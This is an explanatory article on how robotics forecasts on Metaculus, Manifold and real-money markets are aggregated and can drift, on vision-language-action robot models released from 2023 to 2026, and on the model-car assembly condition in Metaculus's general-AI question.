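# Robotics forecasts on Metaculus, Manifold and similar platforms, before and after vision-language-action robot models

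## How forecasting platforms work, and how a forecast can move without news

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect many people's estimates of future events and publish one combined figure, which changes as people change their minds. Metaculus users submit probabilities and are scored on their accuracy. Manifold users bet play money, while Polymarket and Kalshi users bet real money. Alongside questions about elections and wars, there are some about robots, such as when a machine will assemble a model car from the instructions or whether a reliable household robot will exist before 2030.

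The vision-language-action model (VLA), introduced in 2023 as a new approach to robot control, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on recordings that pair a robot's camera images with the movements it made. In use, the model takes in an image and the instruction, outputs a short burst of movement, then repeats the process with a new image. Developers hope the web training will help it handle objects and requests that never appeared in the robot recordings. Examples include Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and Gemini Robotics (2025), and π0 (2024) from the startup Physical Intelligence.

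Forecasts on these sites can shift for months without any robot news, and some can stay still through big news, because of how the questions work and how the sites calculate their forecasts. The difference between a forecast from before the release of a vision-language-action model and one from after it therefore may not measure the release's effect.

### Dates and deadlines

Every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine how it is settled. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and only its administrators can rule on whether events have met them. Robot questions come in two forms.

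Forecasters answer "Will it happen before X?" with a single probability and "When will it happen?" with a probability curve over a range of dates, which they draw using sliders. Metaculus reports three points on the crowd's combined curve. The median is the date by which the crowd gives a 50% probability that the event has happened, and the quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. Many date questions have an open upper end, so forecasters can put some probability on outcomes later than the last date on the scale.

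A date forecast can be converted into a probability forecast, within limits. If the crowd's lower quartile for some robot task is the start of 2030, the crowd gives a 25% chance that it happens before 2030. The conversion only works between questions with matching resolution criteria, and two questions that both mention household robots may require very different machines. Some changes in a forecast also don't show in the median. After a new model is released, forecasters could decide that early success is more likely and move the lower quartile two years earlier, while the median stays the same.

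### The community prediction

Metaculus calls its combined forecast the community prediction. It takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest starting at 1, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. On a yes/no question, the community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half the total weight on either side. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), which collected crowd forecasts from five platforms, gives the same exponential weight but applies it to each person's successive forecasts. Metaculus's own rules, which apply it across people using only their latest forecasts, are the better source.

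Under this formula, as a rule of thumb, on a question with n forecasters, about √n of them need to enter or update a forecast to change the community prediction substantially.

On a question with 1,800 forecasters, the newest 42 forecasts (about the square root of 1,800, or 2.3% of the crowd) carry about 40% of the total weight. The newest 200 carry over 90%, and the oldest carry almost none. If 42 people updated their forecasts on a yes/no question and all went higher than everyone else, the community prediction would rise to roughly the 83rd percentile of the other forecasts, counted by weight.

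With 19 forecasters, the rule gives about 4. The newest four forecasts carry 47% of the weight and the newest alone carries 14%, so a jump on a question this small may reflect one person's optimism. But an analysis in the Metaculus Journal found that individual contributions mostly have small effects on the community prediction, though in about 10% of cases they can change its accuracy score by more than 2%.

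By default, Metaculus now withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. On a ten-year question, that means after one year. Withdrawn forecasts don't count toward the community prediction, so the n in the rule should be the number of active forecasts, not the number of people who ever took part. If only 800 of those 1,800 people still have an active forecast, about 28 new forecasts are enough to move the community prediction.

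Withdrawals can also directly change the community prediction, even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction falls to 50% the next day.

Reaffirming has a similar effect. A forecaster who still believes an old forecast can press a button to enter it again, and it then counts as new and gets more weight. Metaculus encourages this in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* because it should improve the aggregate. But if a few people with very late dates reaffirm in the same week, the community median moves later, and on a chart the change will look just like a reaction to news.

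Crowd forecasts may also respond too slowly to news. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that the scoring then in use rewarded people for copying the community prediction, and that the copiers made it "sticky" because they seldom came back to update. Metaculus has since replaced that points system, so the incentive may be weaker now. If a crowd takes in news slowly, a move in one direction should tend to be followed by another in the same direction. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for this pattern and found slight momentum from one day to the next (a correlation of perhaps 0.1 on the largest questions) and none over two days. That's reassuring about the platform as a whole, but the author had little confidence that the result holds for any particular question, so it may not hold for a robot question with 19 forecasters.

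### How a bet becomes a probability

On Manifold and the real-money sites, people trade shares. A YES share pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If YES shares trade at 0.30, traders as a group are behaving as if the chance were about 30%, so people read the price as a probability. Metaculus has no shares or prices, and the company says firmly in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it is not a prediction market.

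Manifold's currency is mana, a play money that users can't turn back into cash, according to an early version of Manifold's documentation. Traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side, because an automated market maker, a pool of YES and NO shares with a pricing formula, will always trade with them. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, every trade in a yes/no market created after March 15, 2022 must keep a weighted geometric mean of the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool constant.

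In the simplest case, with equal weights, that means the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares stays fixed. Say the pool holds 100 of each, so the product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. A trader bets 50 mana on YES. The system turns the mana into 50 YES and 50 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now has 150 of each. It then gives the trader 83.3 YES shares, which leaves 66.7 in the pool and brings the product back to 10,000. Because YES shares are now scarcer than NO shares, the price rises to 69%. With 1,000 of each in the pool at the start, the same bet would have moved the price to only 52%.

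One bet can move the price sharply even in an old, busy market if the pool is small, and a long history of trading doesn't guarantee a large pool. As Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains, past trades match YES buyers with NO buyers and lock their shares away. A new trade needs a counterparty when it is placed, either the market maker or a limit order, which is another user's standing offer to trade at a stated price.

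Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, which consist entirely of traders' standing offers to buy or sell. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting* describes Polymarket as using an automated market maker, which was true in its early years. The only description of order books found for this comparison is in the *FAQ* of OutcomeX, a smaller site with the same design. An order there stays at its chosen price until someone takes the other side or the trader cancels it. The best-priced offer trades first, and ties go to the earliest. If the highest bid for YES is 27 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 31 cents, the implied probability is around 29%. When nobody posts new offers, the last traded price can become outdated.

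Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* gives the standard argument for trusting these prices. If a market were consistently worse than the best expert, anyone could get rich by betting on the expert's opinion, and those bets would correct the price. This argument is good for an election next month but weaker for a question about robots in 2030, because the trader who corrects the price has to leave money in the market until the question resolves. In an Astral Codex Ten comment thread, someone writing on Manifold's behalf conceded the point about ten-year markets and mentioned loans to traders as a possible fix.

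A market price can fall without news because traders' money is tied up for less time as the closing date approaches. Suppose an event four years off has a true probability of 2%, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A NO share has a 98% chance of paying 1 dollar in four years, so it's worth about 84 cents today. Traders don't gain by paying more than that, so the YES price can stay as high as 16 cents without being corrected. With one year left, that limit is about 6 cents. The price could therefore fall from 16% to 6% over three years with no news. The effect is smaller if the platform pays interest on open positions.

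Play money has the same problem, because mana in one market can't be used in another. Jokes can also distort prices in small markets. Another commenter in the same Astral Codex Ten thread said they had bet 11 mana, worth about 11 cents, on Elon Musk in a market about the US presidency as a joke. Musk was born abroad and can't hold the office. Another user added 100 mana, and Musk's probability in the market was still 5%.

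Crowds on these sites do better than guessing. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* reports Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.130 for Metaculus, 0.155 for Manifold and 0.158 for Polymarket on yes/no questions. Answering 50% every time scores 0.250. The sites asked different questions, so the scores can't be used to rank them. The scores also cover only questions that have already been resolved, which excludes those about the 2030s.

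### Elapsed-time drift

Finally, forecasts on every platform can move without news because time passes and the event doesn't happen.

Suppose a market asks whether something will happen before 2030, and it stands at 50% at the start of 2024, with six years to go. If two years pass without the event or any relevant news, the market should fall below 50%, because a third of the time in which the event could have happened is gone.

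To put a number on this, assume the event has the same chance h of happening in each year. The probability of getting through T years without it is (1 − h)^T, so if P is the probability that it happens by the deadline:

1 − P = (1 − h)^T

Later on, with only T′ years left, the same reasoning gives 1 − P′ = (1 − h)^T′. Put the two together and h drops out:

P′ = 1 − (1 − P)^(T′/T)

The new probability depends only on the old one and on the time left now divided by the time left then. In the example, P′ = 1 − 0.5^(4/6), or 37%. The market has fallen 13 points, from 50%, even though forecasters are no more pessimistic about robots.

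A constant yearly chance is convenient to assume but probably not what most people believe about robots. Someone who expects the technology to keep improving will put most of the probability in the later years, so their forecast falls only a little if the early years pass without the event. Someone who thinks the current burst of progress offers the best chance, and that interest will fade, will see their forecast fall a lot in those early years. All three views in the table start at 50%. The yearly chance rises steadily from zero in the second view and falls steadily to zero at the deadline in the third.

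| Start of year | Constant chance | Rising chance | Falling chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2026 | 37% | 46% | 27% |
| 2028 | 21% | 32% | 7% |
| 2029 | 11% | 19% | 2% |

All three columns go down. If the price in a deadline market holds steady for two years, its traders have become more optimistic, setting aside pricing quirks.

For "when" questions, the drift shows up as a later date. With a constant 10% chance per year, the median stays about 6.6 years away for as long as the event hasn't happened, so the median date moves later by one day per day, and the quartiles move with it. The drift is slower when the yearly chance is rising. If that chance climbs steadily from zero and the median starts out ten years away, two uneventful years move the median date only about two and a half months later. When the yearly chance is falling, the median date moves later by more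 than a day per day.

If a forecaster's curve put 4% on a year that has now passed without the event, the new median is the date that used to be the 52nd percentile, whatever the curve's shape. Metaculus users have to make this change themselves by entering a new forecast, so on a question with little activity the combined forecast probably shifts late and in jumps.

Elapsed time alone can only move a median later, because ruling out the dates that have passed shifts it further along the old curve. Suppose a median slips by six months over a year. If forecasters had assumed a constant chance of the event, the passing year alone would have moved the median by twelve months, so the smaller slip means they have become somewhat more hopeful. If they had assumed a steeply rising chance, the year alone might have moved it by only one or two months, so a six-month slip means they have become less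 hopeful.

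## What the robot models showed, and when

Nine releases between July 2023 and April 2026 seem most likely to have changed robot forecasts, but they showed quite different abilities. RT-2, for example, was good at working out which object a person meant but bad at folding a towel, so it gave forecasters more reason to rethink questions about following instructions than questions about assembling a model car.

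| Month | Model | Developer | Main advance | Forecasts it bears on most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | RT-2 | Google DeepMind | Using web knowledge to pick and place objects | Following instructions |
| October 2024 | π0 | Physical Intelligence | Long two-handed jobs, such as laundry and box building | Fine assembly |
| February 2025 | Helix | Figure | Control of a humanoid's upper body | Household work |
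| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics | Google DeepMind | Precise jobs lasting minutes | Fine assembly, following instructions |
| April 2025 | π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | Tidying homes it had never seen | Unfamiliar homes |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Google DeepMind | Reasoning in words before moving | Following instructions |
| November 2025 | π*0.6 | Physical Intelligence | Learning from practice | Reliability |
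| April 2026 | π0.7 | Physical Intelligence | One model matching several specialists | All four kinds |
| April 2026 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Google DeepMind | Interpreting scenes and planning | Following instructions |

The release dates are given only to the month, so a forecast recorded in the same month as a release could come from before or after it. Three models came out between February and April 2025 and two in April 2026, so it is hard to attribute a change in forecasts during those months to one model.

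Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is an embodied reasoning (ER) model rather than a VLA. Models in that line interpret camera images, plan, and write code for robots, but don't output movements directly.

### RT-2 and following instructions

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) treats a robot arm's movements as text. At each step, the arm needs to know how far to shift its hand in each of three directions, how far to turn it around each of three axes, and how far to open the gripper. RT-2 divides each of these into 256 levels, so a movement becomes a short string of whole numbers, with one more to signal that the task is finished. A model that could already answer questions about photographs then learned to answer what the robot should do next, using these numbers instead of words.

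The robot recordings came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. The team mixed them with the original web images and text so that the model would retain what it had learned from the web data. This seems to have helped. The largest version's success rate in unfamiliar tests was 63% after further training on the mixture, compared with 52% after further training on the robot recordings alone.

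Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better than its predecessor RT-1 on tasks from the training data, with both succeeding a little over 90% of the time. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 averaged 62% and RT-1 averaged 32%. The team also tried some odd requests, such as moving a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift or a banana to the sum of two plus one. The better version of RT-2 succeeded at 60% of these and RT-1 at 17%.

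RT-2's manual skill was less impressive. The robot learned no new movements from the web training, and Brohan and colleagues listed wiping, using tools, folding a towel and grasping an object by its handle among its weaknesses. Even the tests in unfamiliar conditions mostly involved picking things up and putting them down, and at an office desk the success rate fell to about a third. The largest version could choose only one to three movements a second. In July 2023, someone who thought manual skill was holding robots back had little reason to expect robotic assembly any sooner.

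### π0, Gemini Robotics and skilled hands

π0 came 15 months later and was much better with its hands. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, started with a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and added a smaller network, the "action expert", to produce the movements.

RT-2 wrote out its movements number by number, whereas π0 produces a burst of 50 at once. It starts with random noise in place of the 50 movements and cleans this up in ten steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The technique is a form of flow matching. If A(τ) is the partly cleaned-up burst, with τ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), each step is:

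A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 × v

Here v is the network's estimate of the direction from noise towards a sensible movement, given the camera images, the instruction and the robot's current joint positions. During training, the network receives real movements with noise mixed in and learns to estimate the direction back to the real ones. Since π0 can control a robot at 50 movements a second, one burst can cover a second of smooth motion.

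The team trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, then tested it over 10 trials per task. With no further training, it was nearly perfect at folding a shirt already laid flat and at clearing an easy table. For harder jobs, they gave it extra recordings of each task, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 or more for the most complex. These jobs included taking crumpled laundry from a bin and folding it, packing eggs into a carton, and building a cardboard box from a flat sheet.

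π0 earned more than half of the maximum score on each of the complex jobs. The scores give partial credit, so this doesn't mean it succeeded more than half the time. A robot that clears half the dishes in every trial scores 50% without ever finishing the job. Black and colleagues acknowledged that not all of the tasks worked reliably.

Success rates based on few trials are also imprecise. If a robot succeeds in 8 trials out of 10, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Forecasters should probably treat such results as showing that a task is possible, and not read much into the exact percentage.

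The closest π0 came to assembly was building a box, which takes two arms, some bracing against the table and sometimes a second attempt at a fold. But the robot learned from recordings of people building boxes, which are much more helpful than printed instructions.

Gemini Robotics, in March 2025, could do more precise work than earlier models. The large model that interprets the scene is too slow and too demanding to run on the robot, so it runs in a data centre and returns its output in under 160 milliseconds. A small decoder on the robot turns that output into movements. The loop from camera image to movement takes about a quarter of a second, but each loop produces several movements, so the arms still get 50 commands a second.

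*Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports that, with no extra training, the model succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 short tasks. Inserting a shoelace was still very hard. Another 85 tasks mostly tested unfamiliar conditions: new lighting and backgrounds, reworded or misspelled instructions, instructions in another language, and objects of a new shape or in a new place. Gemini Robotics beat both rival systems, including DeepMind's own retrained copy of π0, on every kind of change. The main scores again gave credit for partial progress.

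The team then trained it separately for each of six long jobs, using 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations per job. One job was folding an origami fox. Another was packing a lunch box, which involves sliding bread into a narrow plastic bag and zipping it shut. The average success rate was 79%, over 20 trials per job (12 for a spelling game). The robot packed the lunch box correctly in all 20 trials, a strong result but still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%.

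When the team trained the same network on those demonstrations alone, without the general robot training, it failed at all six jobs. The general training therefore contributed a lot to the model's success. This matters for forecasts because general training only has to happen once. Needing thousands of demonstrations for each new job would be a serious obstacle to a yes on any question about a robot that can assemble whatever someone puts in front of it.

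### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Until 2025, developers usually tested VLAs in rooms much like those in the training recordings. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a VLA in three real homes that did not appear in its training recordings.

π0.5 works in two stages. Given a broad request such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes down the next small step in words, perhaps "pick up pillow". It then outputs the movements for that step. The same network does both. This let the team train it on many kinds of data at once, and only a small part came from the kind of robot they wanted to use. They had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other robots, laboratory tasks and the web.

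In the three homes, the robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. The team reports that π0.5 succeeded consistently in each home. The scores are averaged over 10 trials and roughly measure the share of steps completed.

A more controlled experiment in mock homes is better evidence. The team trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same amount of data for each. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes, so being in an unfamiliar home was little or no handicap for these chores. Versions trained without recordings from other robots did clearly worse, and a version trained without web data did worse with unfamiliar kinds of object.

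This is the 2025 result that should have moved forecasts about household robots, but only to a limited extent, because the tests covered just a handful of tidying tasks and the robot still had clear weaknesses. It struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets, its own arm sometimes blocked its view of a spill, and it could get stuck opening and closing the same drawer.

### π*0.6, π0.7 and reliability

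Physical Intelligence turned to improving reliability with π*0.6 in November 2025. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises a task and learns from how each attempt went. This produced specialised versions of the model for tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

Five months later, a single general model could match the specialists. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, wanted to train on all their data, including clumsy demonstrations, failures and the specialists' practice runs. A model trained on both good and bad examples can learn to do something in between, so they labeled the examples with the speed of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that point. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

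In a laundry experiment, the team kept adding lower-quality recordings to the training set. The model kept improving with the labels but could get worse without them.

π0.7 can also take pictures as instructions. A separate image generator draws what the scene should look like a few seconds from now, such as a hand gripping a fridge door, and the robot tries to make that happen. This helps where words are too vague, since "open the fridge door" doesn't explain how to hold the handle.

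The results cover all four kinds of forecast:

- **Following instructions in new homes.** In 14 scenarios across four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six requests much better than π0.5 had.
- **Skilled work on an unfamiliar robot.** It folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which the team had no laundry recordings at all, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, also folding shirts on that robot for the first time, managed 80.6% by remote control.
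- **Reliability.** It performed about as well as the π*0.6 specialists on their own tasks, and got through laundry and boxes faster.

New appliances were harder. The robot couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"). The team then used those spoken steps to train a planner that gave the robot the same sort of directions, and the robot did about as well without the person. Nobody had to record any new movements. If this works widely, new chores could take much less work to teach, which would reduce the need for thousands of demonstrations.

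Ai and colleagues say success rates are often above 90% on familiar tasks and 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. They add that the training set is so large that it's hard to be certain a task is new to the model.

RT-2's 62% in 2023 falls inside that range, but the tests got harder about as fast as the robots improved over the next three years. RT-2 was mostly picking up cans and toys, while π0.7 was folding shirts on a robot it had never used for laundry.

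If an evening's housework consists of five independent tasks and a robot succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it finishes all five on only 59% of evenings. At 80% per task, it finishes all five on 33% of evenings.

### The household "Olympics"

Outsiders were surprised by how fast robot models were improving. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, ranked from bronze to gold, and demonstrated them himself. They were ordinary chores rather than athletic feats. One of the easier ones was opening a door with a round knob, and the gold tasks included unlocking a door with a key and buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt.

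Holson expected robots to do some of the bronze tasks within a month or two, and thought the hardest tasks might take a year or a year and a half. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months, including some gold ones. Its robot washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog poop bag. The robot used only cameras, although Holson had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. A camera on the wrist showed how much the fingers and the bread squashed, which was enough to make up for the lack of touch.

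Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Unlike most forecasts, this expert's revision has a date and a stated reason. Holson also stressed that a robot that works on video may fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

Physical Intelligence could also prepare for each challenge. Holson says a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and the model learns from the recordings. By April 2026 such preparation mattered less. π0.7 performed nearly as well as specialist models on several of the Olympic tasks, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out, without separate training for each one.

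Broader surveys were less optimistic that spring. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) called AI's move into physical spaces "still early". Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports the index's finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. This is compatible with 11 out of 15 on Holson's list, because a robot trained for challenges its team picked will do far better than one facing a long list of chores. A forecasting question about a general household robot is closer to the second case.

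### Language models take the lead

The results changed again in autumn 2026, mainly because of models other than VLAs. On November 23, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that two general language models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, held the top two places in its Robot Intelligence Index. Both control robots by writing code. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it has a commercial interest in people following its rankings.

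The index combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating per system, on the same kind of scale as chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. For a lead of D points:

odds = 10^(D/400)

π0, the top system in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra has 2,051. The lead of about 800 points gives odds of roughly 100 to 1.

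These odds describe how often one system beats another, regardless of the margin. A system that did slightly better than π0 on every benchmark could have enormous odds of beating it and still fail at most tasks. Playground is referring to these odds when it writes that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026.

A simpler measure, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, also jumped. Playground, which has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025, found that this share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, and then to 43% in three months.

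Precision tasks, which are the most relevant to assembly forecasts, showed no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026. In the next three months, the leading model's odds rose 21-fold, or about 530 rating points. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded in August 2026 that progress on precision tasks had stalled, but that conclusion was out of date by November.

Playground thinks, on indirect evidence, that AI companies have started training their language models specifically for robot use. Across 21 language models, coding skill mostly predicts skill with robots (a rank correlation of 0.81), but GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher than its coding ability predicts and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 190 points higher. Something other than coding must have improved, though Playground concedes that public results can't yet show what. Other recent models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon,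 are close to the old trend. Dedicated robot models have also kept improving, at the slower pace of the past two years.

Not every test favours language models working alone. Anthropic found that they handled objects far better through a VLA than by controlling the arm directly. However, the VLA did better alone than with a language model in charge. Earlier language models lost most of the VLA's value, while the best current ones preserve most of it, and the strongest also help with tasks the VLA can't do by itself. Which approach works best may depend a lot on the task and on how the language model connects to the robot.

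Robot rankings also call for caution more generally, because testing on real hardware is expensive and people have begun to game the results. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams signed up as judges for RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot models, and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

The weakest results in Playground's article come from real robots, and they fall far short of what a useful household robot would need, whatever the index rating. The best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in the RoboDojo-RC benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use.

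Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best system will finish about nine in ten of those tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. The savings come entirely from fewer failed attempts, since nine times as many successes means roughly a ninth of the time and money per success. The projection extrapolates a full year from less than three months of rapid progress. At the slower two-year pace, the best system would finish about a quarter of the tasks a year from now.

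## The model-car requirement in Metaculus's general-AI question

Forecasters on Metaculus question 5121 predict when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. One condition is that the system can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, so the answer depends partly on how well robots can do precise manual work.

Matthew Barnett wrote the question, which opened on August 23, 2020, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The wording may not have been final then. On October 8, Jacob Pfau asked for feedback on a new question of Barnett's, probably this one, in a comment on Linch's *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (2020).

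### Four conditions for one system

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors the question, reproduces its conditions. The system must be able to:

- pass as human in a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble the model car, or an equivalent, from instructions
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
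- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with one attempt at each

The exam thresholds are the same ones that Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, quoted in February 2025.

A single "unified" system has to meet all four conditions, so a developer can't qualify by combining four specialised programs. Examples of "unified" in the criteria include a system that can explain its reasoning on an exam question, or name objects and report its progress while it builds the car.

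This limits how much forecasters can learn from a new VLA. π0 can fold laundry, but nobody expects it to pass a programming test. Language models that control robots by writing code, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are more plausible candidates, because the same system can hold a conversation and take the exams. A language model that leaves the movements to a separate VLA is harder to judge, because the VLA is a specialised part but the language model could still report on the work as it happens.

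The question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the conditions, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it does, or a committee can decide by majority vote. The committee is the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. In each case, the answer is the date the system and its abilities were first described publicly, even if the committee votes months later.

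### The robot condition, phrase by phrase

The system must have "general robotic capabilities" and be able to build the car autonomously "when equipped with appropriate actuators", the motors and grippers that turn commands into movement. Under this wording, developers can choose arms and hands to suit the job, including ones they designed for tiny screws.

The requirement could also be read more loosely, to mean that the system would be able to build the car if given good enough hands, even if no such hands exist yet. The next sentence of the condition mentions a demonstration, which suggests real hardware. But it only says that a demonstration is sufficient, and the question can also be resolved by a statement from the developers.

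"Autonomously" rules out remote control and probably also the spoken coaching that helped π0.7 with the air fryer. An automated planner that gives the same directions might be acceptable if it counts as part of the unified system.

The instructions must be "human-readable", so the robot has to work from something like the printed booklet rather than a file of ready-made movements. But the condition doesn't limit how much the robot can practise beforehand. A developer could record thousands of builds of this exact Ferrari, much as the Gemini Robotics team did for its long tasks, and train a model on them before giving it the booklet. The words "general robotic capabilities" count against such a system, but a single successful build wouldn't show whether the robot had general skills or had only been trained to build this car.

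The requirement is loosest about what the robot has to build. The robot can assemble the Ferrari "or the equivalent", and a "sufficiently similar demonstration" is also enough. The criteria don't specify whether equivalence depends on the number of parts, the tools or the difficulty. A toy made of 450 plastic bricks has about as many pieces as the Ferrari, but needs no glue, screws or flexible hoses.

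Under the criteria, Metaculus administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. The criteria don't specify a judge for the car, so either the administrators, under their general power to resolve questions, or the committee would decide a disputed case. The copy of the Metaculus page from February 22, 2025 doesn't include the comments, where forecasters would normally ask about such cases, so it can't show whether the administrators have already ruled on one.

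### The kit

De Agostini first released the kit in 2014 as a partwork, sold in instalments of a few parts each. *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, an entry in Scalemates' database of model kits, lists Centauria and Agora Models as later sellers. The finished car is 55 cm long and weighs 2.65 kg. Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* lists about 450 parts, mostly die-cast metal and plastic, and a working suspension. The kit isn't suitable for children under 14.

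Even the first job is awkward for a robot. In Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), the builder cuts out a thin sponsor logo, soaks it in warm water for about 30 seconds until it starts to come away from its backing, and slides it onto the front spoiler with tweezers. The guide recommends moving it with a cotton bud because fingers could damage it. After the logos have dried for several hours, the builder scrapes the chrome off where the brackets will go, since glue doesn't stick to chrome, without scratching anything else.

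Identifying the parts is also difficult. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* lists 16 types of screw, most of them about 2 mm thick. Types J and N have the same length, thickness and round silver head, but J has a coarser thread because it has to cut its own groove in plastic. Six engine trumpets differ only in height, and the builder tells them apart by the numbers printed on their packaging, so a robot that tipped all the parts out onto the table would make them harder to identify.

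The engine has twelve spark plug leads, each 8 or 10 cm long. To fit a cap to a lead, the builder widens the end of the lead with a cocktail stick, to a depth of no more than 2 mm. The leads must then run in front of the trumpets and under a flange to their pins. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 03*, the builder next adds twelve fuel lines, each along a route shown in a drawing. This work is similar to the shoelace task that Gemini Robotics struggled with, but at a smaller scale.

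The builder also has to use the right amount of force. Two halves of the engine need a firm push, but the mesh on the trumpets deforms if pressed. When a pin doesn't fit, the guide tells the builder to enlarge the hole slightly with a file. The builder has to tighten the front wheel's screw fully and then loosen it half a turn, or the wheel won't spin. The real kit can be harder to assemble than the guide suggests. The hobbyist Spiro, in *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4*, complained of very hard rubber tyres and of suspension screws that needed a lot of force and some heat to go in.

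The robot must also remember what it has done, or be able to work it out by looking. Some early joins are temporary, so gluing them would cause trouble later. In stage 106, the builder takes off the rear wing and the shock absorbers, fits a new support and puts the shock absorbers back. The guide refers the builder to stage 75 for help.

The car has a standard rear wing by stage 103 of 112. Most of the remaining work in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12* goes into a different wing, rain tyres and display stands. The Metaculus condition requires "satisfactory" assembly, so a judge could reasonably accept a car without these extras.

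### The weak-AI question

Metaculus also has an easier question with no robot condition. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on January 18, 2020, seven months before the general-AI question. In October 2020 its criteria still called the target "an artificial general intelligence". They had four tests:

- a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
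- at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to
- a score at the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, working from images of the pages
- the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with all 24 rooms explored after less than 100 hours of play

A typical college-educated person should find all of this easy, but the general-AI question requires only that at least some humans can do each of its tasks.

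Unlike the car condition, the weak-AI question also restricts practice. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, and the limit on playing time stops it from learning the game by brute repetition. Its committee has a narrower role too. The question's author and two experts vote only if people disagree about whether a system qualifies, according to the copy from Our World in Data (2023).

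If forecasters revise the general-AI date after a robot model comes out but leave the weak-AI date alone, robots are a plausible reason. If both dates move together, language models are a more likely cause. This comparison is rough because the questions also differ in their exams and coding tests.

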